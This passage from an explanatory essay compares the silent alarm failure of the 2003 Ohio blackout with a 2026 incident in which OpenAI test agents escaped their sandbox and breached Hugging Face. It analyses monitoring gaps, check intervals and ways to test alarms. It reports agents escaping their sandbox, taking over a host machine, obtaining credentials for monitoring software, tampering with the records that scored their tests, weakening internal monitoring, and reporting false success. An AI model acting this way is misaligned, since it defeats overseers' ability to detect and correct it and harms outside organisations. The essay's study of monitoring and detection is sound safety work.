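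Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". "Should have" is right for the alert of 27 June, because the responders knew that the agents were using the server in ways nobody had intended, and stopping a test would have had little downside.

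### The replay and the September incident

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said it used the time partly to extend its monitoring to more of its work. The expanded system starts with checks that need little computing power and follows up with ones that need more, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns inside the model, a second model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines anything suspicious. For the most sensitive training runs, monitoring starts with the second model.

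The timing of these checks limits how quickly the system can raise an alert. On those sensitive runs, the second model reviews an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its work to free up memory. If a turn lasted six hours without a summary, an escape at the start could go unreviewed for all six. OpenAI is moving to checks at most 30 minutes apart. If an escape then happened at a random moment, the next check would follow within 15 minutes on average.

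OpenAI tested the system by replaying the activity recorded in July. Business Today reported that in this test the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had responded as slowly as it did on 19 July, it would still have had a day left before the breach.

But the replay's two figures do not fit the rest of OpenAI's timeline well. Together they suggest an escape roughly 31 hours before the breach, but agents had reached the internet 76.5 hours before it. OpenAI probably counted from a later escape, on the night of 9 July, when an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox got past the network controls. If so, the alert would have come almost two days after the first internet access.

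It would also have come too late for Modal's customer, because agents broke into the customer's application 44 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's belief that responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services". That is plausible for Hugging Face, but it is true for Modal's customer only if "more than 30 hours" meant more than 44.

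In the September incident, a model found a fault in the network settings during a training run and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Detection therefore took at most 18 minutes, compared with eleven and a half days in July. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

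Both results are OpenAI's own figures. The Spanish-language site Diario TI pointed out that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. METR and Redwood examined how the agents behaved in July, over a period that OpenAI had defined. METR took no payment for this, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models (METR, 2026).

The replay also had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI has acknowledged that, while investigating the incident, it improved its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor tuned on an incident should be good at finding that incident, but it is harder to tell how well it would detect an unfamiliar one. The number of false alarms also matters, since responders who get dozens a day may dismiss a real one.

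The September result is better evidence because the monitors had to catch an escape as it happened, but it is only one case and can't establish what share of escapes they catch. A system that catches half of all escapes could have caught this one, and so could a system that catches only 5 percent, though that is less likely. If the monitors missed other escapes that month, OpenAI may not know about them.

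An alert also has to lead to a decision. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders knew that the activity was real and thought it acceptable. OpenAI also plans to define which behaviour requires escalation and who can stop a run, which addresses that mistake more directly.

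### Why nobody knew sooner

A developer can learn late what its agents have done because it does not monitor them, because warnings do not reach anyone who can act, or because the monitoring has stopped working, as FirstEnergy's alarms had in 2003. The evidence from 2026 points mostly to a lack of monitoring.

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example. OpenAI had software that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but did not run it on the tests that led to the break-in. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs. Its network security software covered the test environment, but OpenAI reports no alert from it between 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet,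 and 19 July. The failure to run the chain-of-thought software on these tests is closer to MISO's missing data link for the Stuart-Atlanta line than to FirstEnergy's frozen alarm processor.

The late May sighting was a warning that did not reach the people who needed it. Responders received the 27 June alert but decided not to stop the test, so better monitoring alone would not have helped that day.

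A lack of monitoring is the most likely explanation for the late detection of the Medicare portal access, since it happened in June, when OpenAI's monitoring coverage was still partial. Anthropic's case may be similar, because staff who believed that a test could not reach real organisations would have had little reason to look for break-ins. ITPro's view that all the documented cases lacked monitoring and controls supports both guesses but is too general to confirm either.

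There is no sign that monitoring had stopped in any of the three cases, though this can happen. OpenAI said in October that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Where the comparison with Ohio fails

FirstEnergy's alarm software failure and the trees under its lines were separate problems that coincided by chance. An AI agent, unlike a power line, can interfere with its own monitoring, so the monitoring may be most likely to fail when the agent is doing something it should not. A long record of reliable monitoring during ordinary work is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring will work when an agent misbehaves, for much the same reason that three million hours without the bug appearing were weak evidence that GE's alarm software was sound.

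In July the agents tried to alter records of their own work, mainly to fool the software that scored the tests. OpenAI found that none of these attempts changed the logs its monitors read, and found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. On 19 July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring software, but OpenAI does not report that they used them.

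Unlike power lines, AI agents can also report on themselves. In November, TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* described a coding assistant that sent a file containing company passwords to an outside AI service in 10 sessions over three weeks. In one session, the assistant pointed out that it had leaked secrets and advised replacing them. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company whose product monitored the session. Such reports are useful but unreliable. Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber told ITPro that an agent will sometimes take a harmful action and then report that everything went fine.

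AI developers can stop the damage more easily than FirstEnergy could. To save the grid, FirstEnergy would have had to cut off 1,500 megawatts of customers, and it mostly lacked the equipment to do so. A developer can stop a program with a command and loses mainly computing time and research progress, so it can justify acting on much weaker evidence than a grid operator can. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which appeared by early December, describes using counts of suspicious behaviour during training to help decide whether to continue.

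A developer can stop software quickly only if it knows where every copy is running. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. It then took until 23 July to shut down all the work that it knew used the same family of models, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

Stopping an agent also does not undo what it has done. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a stolen key and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator rights. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 message-board repositories. Copied passwords stay useful until somebody changes them, whereas shedding load on a power grid immediately reduces the strain on the remaining lines.

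The time available may also shrink as models improve. In Ohio it depended on heat, wind and tree height, but at Hugging Face it depended on how fast the agents could find a way in. Once they could run commands on one server, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

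## What makes an alarm system fail quietly, and what reveals it

FirstEnergy's alarms froze, and OpenAI had no suitable monitor on the tests that went wrong. In both cases the people in charge received no warning and carried on. The same thing happened at Überlingen and Buncefield, and each time the missing information was available somewhere else.

| Case | What failed | Who knew | Where the truth was available | What revealed the failure |
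|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | The alarm processor froze | Nobody, though IT staff knew that servers had failed | Breaker displays, and data at MISO and AEP | Callers reported trips that were missing from the log |
| MISO, 2003 | The state estimator stopped running every five minutes | The analyst who had switched off its trigger, but he forgot | The age of the last solution | Staff noticed after 93 minutes |
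| Überlingen, 2002 | Planned work disconnected the visual conflict alert | Perhaps the technicians, but not the controller | The radar picture, and the alert in Karlsruhe | The investigation after the collision |
| Buncefield gauge, 2005 | The gauge stuck | Nobody that night | The pipeline's flow data | The overflow |
| Buncefield switch, 2005 | The test lever was in the wrong position | Nobody | The lever itself | The investigation after the explosion |
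| OpenAI, July 2026 | No chain-of-thought monitor covered the tests | Presumably the staff who chose what to monitor | Hugging Face's evidence of the break-in | A later attack on OpenAI's own systems |

None of these safeguards gave any sign that it was missing. The table can't show how often alarms fail quietly, because almost all of these failures were discovered through an accident or a break-in.

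Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008), in *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*, distinguish "signalled" failures of a grid's computers from "masked" ones. In their model, if operators know that part of their monitoring is down when a line fails, the main consequence is longer repairs. If the monitoring failure is masked, the outage becomes more severe, and they give the 2003 blackout as an example. The model is qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate how much more severe.

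### How much silence is worth as evidence

Suppose a grid has trouble in 1 percent of situations, and a working alarm catches 99 percent of that trouble and never sounds without cause. In 10,000 situations, 100 involve trouble, and the alarm misses one of them. It is also silent in the 9,900 situations without trouble, so when the alarm is silent, the chance of trouble is 1 in 9,901, or about 0.01 percent.

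If the alarm is dead one time in ten, it will miss 10 of the 100 cases for that reason and about one more because it is imperfect even when working. The chance of trouble when the alarm is silent is then 0.11 percent, eleven times as high as before. If the alarm is certainly dead, silence provides no information and the chance stays at 1 percent.

In general, if *p* is the chance of trouble before anyone considers the alarm, *s* is the share of trouble that a working alarm catches, and *d* is the chance that the alarm is dead, the chance that trouble produces no alarm is

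*m* = *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)

and Bayes' rule gives the chance of trouble after silence as

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

The table uses this formula to compare an alarm that catches 99 percent of trouble with a perfect one.

| Chance that the alarm is dead | Chance of trouble after silence, if a working alarm catches 99% | If a working alarm catches everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
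| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

If an alarm is dead one time in ten, replacing its detector with a perfect one lowers the chance of trouble when the alarm is silent only from 0.11 to 0.10 percent. Keeping the old detector but making the alarm dead only 1 percent of the time lowers that chance to 0.02 percent. An alarm that is certain to be working but misses one case in ten is exactly as informative as a perfect one that is dead one time in ten.

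FirstEnergy's operators had good reason to trust their alarms at 14:14. If the alarms were out for ten hours a year, the chance that they were down at any given moment was about 0.1 percent, too small to matter. AEP's call at 14:32 should have weakened that trust. If it had persuaded the operators that the alarms were as likely to be down as working, hearing no alarm would have lowered a 1 percent chance of trouble only to about 0.5 percent, even before they considered what AEP said about the line.

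If an alarm system normally sounds often, a long silence is evidence that it has failed. At FirstEnergy's usual rate, a working system had about a 1 in 800 chance of staying quiet for 15 minutes. An operator who initially saw a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarms had failed should have raised that estimate to about 44 percent after 15 quiet minutes and nearly 90 percent after 20. Because real alarms come in clusters, the true probabilities would be lower, but they would still rise with every quiet minute.

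Nobody could have noticed the failure of Buncefield's switch this way. The switch was meant to operate only if a tank was about to overflow, which might never happen, so a working switch and a broken one would both be silent for years. Someone has to test such a device to find out whether it works.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose a device fails at an average rate *r*, only a test can reveal the fault, and staff test it at intervals of *T*. The chance that it fails between two tests is about *rT*. The failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average the device is dead for half of it. The share of time that it is dead is therefore about

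*rT* / 2

For a device that fails once in ten years, the rule gives 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5 percent, with yearly tests and about 0.014 percent with daily tests. The rule is accurate as long as *rT* is small. The exact formula in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) gives 4.8 percent for yearly tests.

The chance that the device is dead rises from almost zero just after a yearly test to nearly 10 percent just before the next one, which the average doesn't show.

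The rule also assumes that the test finds every fault. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, model safety devices whose tests find only 90 or 70 percent of the hidden faults. The rest stay hidden for the full eight years they model, unless a real emergency exposes them. The table applies the 90 percent figure to the device that fails once in ten years.

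| Test interval | Share of time dead if tests find every fault | If tests find 90% of faults, over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 5% | 8.5% |
| Monthly | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Daily | 0.014% | 4.0% |

Testing more than once a month barely helps, because almost all the remaining dead time comes from the tenth of faults that the test can't find. Staff would do better to improve the test. An extreme case was Buncefield's backup switch, which could pass every test and still not work.

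How quickly people learn of a fault usually matters more than how quickly they repair it. In one of Brissaud and Oliveira's cases, repairs take a day on average and tests come every six months. Protection is lost for one day on average if the device reports the fault immediately, but for about three months if the fault is found only by a test.

Companies can easily underestimate this lost time because they can log only the outages they know about. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), on the protection systems of nuclear plants, therefore calculates both the total time a system is unavailable and the part that comes after someone has detected the failure. For a device that fails once in ten years, is tested yearly and takes a day to repair, the known outages add up to about 0.03 percent of the time. The total is 5 percent, more than 180 times as high.

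### When the backup has the same fault

If two alarm channels are each dead 5 percent of the time and fail independently, both are dead 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If instead a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, those shared failures alone leave both channels dead 0.5 percent of the time. The remaining failures, 4.5 percent for each channel, coincide another 0.2 percent of the time. The total is about 0.7 percent, almost three times the figure for independent channels.

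A third channel would reduce 0.25 percent to about 0.01 percent if all failures were independent. If a tenth of failures disabled all three channels, the third channel would reduce 0.7 percent only to about 0.5 percent. A tenth is plausible, since Brissaud and Oliveira assume 2 to 10 percent, depending on the kind of fault. After the first backup, engineers therefore gain more by removing shared causes than by adding channels.

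They also warn against multiplying averages, as the calculation above does. If staff test both channels on the same day each year, both are most likely to be dead just before that day. Even if the channels fail independently, this schedule leaves both dead about 0.33 percent of the time instead of 0.25 percent. Testing them six months apart lowers this to about 0.21 percent. It also exposes a shared fault sooner, if whoever finds one channel dead immediately checks the other.

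On 12 June 2025 a single fault disrupted both Google Cloud, which rents computers and software to other companies, and the page meant to tell customers about outages. Ventrata, whose online checkout was affected, reprints Google's incident report in full in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). In the report, Google traces the outage to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota.

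On 29 May Google added a quota check to Service Control that crashed when it read a blank field. Google released the code one region at a time, which normally limits the damage from a bug, but the faulty code didn't run until 12 June, when someone added a policy with blank fields at about 10:45 Pacific time. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Each region had its own copy of the program and its data, but every copy had the same bug and received the same bad policy.

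Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. Customers waited about an hour for Google's first notice because the outage also took down the infrastructure behind the status page. SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the first update at 11:46. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, and it failed along with the services it tracked. GitLab's *Incident Review* records that staff at GitLab, a software company, had trouble reaching Google's management console and could not load Google's support page.

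Google's report does not describe what visitors to the status page saw during that hour. A page that failed to load would at least have signaled trouble, but one still showing an earlier all-clear would have hidden it, like the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts. Google promised to keep its monitoring and announcements working even when its cloud is down. Customers can also run a small program on another company's computers that sends Google Cloud a request every minute and alerts them if no answer comes.

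Google had a similar problem with backup power at a British data centre on 20 October 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), an underground cable fault cut off the one power feed in use while the other was disconnected for repairs. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, should have started the generators. Both ran the same logic and used the same sensors, which measured voltage on the utility's side of the open breaker. That side was still live, so neither controller detected that the building had lost power. The generators never started, and the batteries ran out within about seven minutes.

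The site tested its generators under load every quarter, most recently six days earlier. Those tests had evidently never covered the loss of one feed while the other was live but disconnected. A third controller with the same logic and sensors would have failed in the same way, but a sensor on the building's side of the breaker would have detected the loss of power.

### What each remedy would have caught

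The remedies differ mainly in which part of the detection layer they check.

| Remedy | Would probably have caught | Would have missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat from the alarm program | FirstEnergy's frozen alarms, and Zurich's missing alert if the workstation expected the signal | Both Buncefield faults | Occasional false alerts |
| End-to-end test | FirstEnergy's alarms, Buncefield's switch and the gap in OpenAI's monitoring | Buncefield's gauge, unless the test fell in the last two hours | Staff time, and the risk of leaving equipment disabled |
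| Cross-check against a second source | FirstEnergy's alarms and Buncefield's gauge | Buncefield's switch | Time spent working out which source is right |
| Timestamps on data | MISO's idle state estimator and FirstEnergy's frozen charts | Buncefield's gauge and Zurich's missing alert | Very little |
| Drilled procedure for working without alarms | Nothing by itself, but it speeds up the response | All of them | Training time |
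| Automatic stop when monitoring is lost | Nothing by itself, but it could have kept OpenAI's unmonitored tests from running | Any loss that nobody has detected | Needless shutdowns |

A heartbeat signal shows only that whatever sends it is running. If FirstEnergy's server had sent one every minute, it would have looked normal for about 74 of the 88 minutes before the operators recognised the failure, although the alarms were frozen throughout. The standby would have kept the signal going when it took over at 14:41, and the signal would have been missing only from 14:54 until the server restart at 15:08.

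Sending the heartbeat from the alarm program, as NERC's rules now allow, is better but can still miss a failure. A program often does several jobs in parallel, and one part can keep sending heartbeats while another is stuck in a loop. Engineers can catch this by having the program process a dummy alarm every minute and send a heartbeat only when it has finished.

An end-to-end test feeds in a known event and checks that the warning reaches the person who must act. FirstEnergy could have set up a dummy breaker that opened every five minutes at a substation. If the alarm didn't reach the operators' screens within a few seconds, a separate program could have telephoned them. They would have known by about 14:20 that their alarms had failed. The test would also have checked the data link and the display, which a heartbeat from the alarm program does not.

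An AI developer could run such a test on its agents by planting a harmless escape in each kind of test environment and checking whether anyone gets an alert. In OpenAI's case, this would have shown that no chain-of-thought monitor covered the security tests. It would have been weaker evidence about whether a real escape would trigger an alert, because a model might behave less obviously than a planted example.

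Cross-checks work only if the second source is independent of the first and responds to the same trouble. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that a few charts in FirstEnergy's control room took their signal directly from instruments, not from the failed computers, and kept working all afternoon. But they mostly showed the grid's frequency, which stayed normal until about 16:09, so they were useless for detecting lost lines. At Buncefield, the pipeline's flow meter would have been an ideal second source.

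Timestamps are the cheapest remedy. If the display for MISO's state estimator had turned red when the last solution was more than ten minutes old, the staff would have found their mistake more than 80 minutes earlier. Timestamps would not have exposed a gauge that kept sending new readings of the same wrong level, as Buncefield's presumably did. They would have helped at FirstEnergy only if applied to the alarms as well as the measurements, for example by displaying the time since the last alarm.

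Once operators know that their alarms have failed, it matters whether they have practised a procedure for working without them. They can check the displays manually, but if a grid fills 100 screens and each takes ten seconds to read, one person needs almost 17 minutes to check them all, and four people sharing them need about 4. When FirstEnergy's screens took 59 seconds to refresh, even four people would have needed almost 25 minutes. The Task Force notes that operators can also telephone a neighbouring control room and use its measurements in place of lost readings. FirstEnergy's operators could have asked MISO to read out breaker positions every few minutes, but they had never practised anything like that.

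If a control room could use only one of these, a frequent automatic end-to-end test would probably be the best choice, because it covers the most links between the equipment and the operator. For a fuel tank, comparing level with flow is better, because a gauge can stick hours after it passes a test.

### False alerts, overload and who monitors the monitor

Checks on alarms can give false alerts. Suppose the alarm program sends a heartbeat every minute and the network loses one in 1,000 at random. A monitor that reacts to every missed beat will give about 1.4 false alerts a day, and staff will soon ignore it. If it waits for two missed beats in a row, false alerts come about once in two years, and with three they practically disappear. Waiting delays a real alert by two or three minutes, which would have made little difference to FirstEnergy's operators. Real networks lose messages in bursts,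 so the true rates would be higher, but waiting for a few missed beats still removes most of the false alerts.

Ordinary false alarms are harder to deal with, because waiting may be too dangerous. If the earlier alarm, which catches 99 percent of trouble, also sounds in 5 percent of situations without trouble, and the chance of trouble is 1 percent, only one alarm in six is real. Operators who have dismissed five false alarms are likely to dismiss the sixth. Adding more alarms of this kind can leave them worse informed.

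Testing the alarm system need not add to operators' workload. A test alarm every five minutes is 288 a day, and operators who had to acknowledge each one would soon do it without looking. Software can receive the test alarms instead and alert someone only when one fails to arrive. The software can't check whether an operator sees or hears the alarm, so an operator should confirm a test alarm personally at the start of each shift. Such a check would have been useful for Zurich's acoustic alert.

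A monitor can also fail, and the risk can be calculated the same way as for backup channels. If the alarm and its monitor are each down 5 percent of the time, the alarm is down without warning 0.25 percent of the time if their failures are independent, and about 0.7 percent if they share a tenth of their failures. A second monitor would help very little unless it avoided those shared causes.

One monitor on separate equipment is usually enough to reveal a failed alarm system, as long as a person regularly checks that the monitor works. It should be much simpler than the alarm system. A timer that alerts someone when a signal stops needs only a few lines of code, whereas FirstEnergy's alarm processor had about a million. The alarm system can also monitor the timer, so that a failure goes unnoticed only if both fail.

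### When it is safe to stop

An automatic stop makes everybody notice a failure that would otherwise be silent. Google's AI models seem to have stopped this way on 27 February 2026, when a faulty configuration change reduced the capacity of the safety filter that all its Gemini models used. Google Cloud reports that customers got error messages for almost two hours. Google does not explain why, but the models apparently could not answer without the filter, so customers got errors instead of unfiltered answers.

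After the June 2025 outage, Google chose the opposite approach for Service Control. It plans to make the program "fail open", so it keeps serving requests when one of its checks breaks. This is sensible for quotas, since a customer who exceeds one for an hour does little harm. It would be dangerous for authorisation checks, because a broken one could give strangers access to private data. Google's report does not specify which checks will fail open.

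The choice depends on what stopping costs. Let *C* be the cost of stopping, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent, and *p* the chance of trouble while the monitoring is out. Stopping is worthwhile if

*C* < *pH*

If the chance of trouble is 1 percent, pausing is worthwhile when the harm, *H*, would be more than 100 times the cost of stopping. Suppose pausing an AI training run until its monitors work again costs $50,000 in idle computers, and a break-in at another company would cost $20 million. The expected harm is $200,000, so the developer should pause, even if several pauses turn out to be needless for each useful one. These figures are illustrative, but AI agents' break-ins have taken days or months to detect, which is a reason to expect *H* to be large when nobody is watching.

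Stopping an AI system can be riskier when people already depend on its work. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. Developers can plan for this by giving such agents a safe stopping point or having a person take over.

A power grid in use can't stop safely, because disconnecting everyone when the alarms fail would cause the blackout that the alarms are there to prevent. *C* would then be as large as *H*. Disconnecting only some customers would do much less harm. Cutting 1,500 megawatts of load could have saved the grid in 2003, and that was about 2.4 percent of the load that the blackout eventually cut off. If harm is proportional to lost load and the cut would certainly have worked, it was worth making once the chance of a wide blackout exceeded 2.4 percent. Frozen alarms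 on a calm day would not justify such a cut, but they would if two or three lines had also failed.

A similar choice arises when grid equipment loses contact with the control centre. *Modeling the Impact of Communication Loss on the Power Grid* (Parandehgheibi, Turitsyn and Modiano, 2015) compares two rules for the affected area. Either all power plants and customers there disconnect, or they continue at their last settings while local equipment adjusts generators and trips overloaded lines. The paper finds that losing communication does not necessarily make this part of the grid fail, and that the effect depends partly on which rule applies. Continuing is often reasonable because the local equipment still works, but the last settings become less suitable as demand changes.

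A control room that loses its alarms should keep the grid running while reducing the risk. Its operators can immediately tell neighbouring control rooms and their reliability coordinator that the alarms have failed, call in extra staff to check the displays, and postpone any maintenance that would take lines out of service. They can also start spare generators so that the grid could survive two failures instead of one. FirstEnergy had no spare generation around Cleveland that afternoon, but it could have taken the other precautions as soon as it knew its alarms had stopped.
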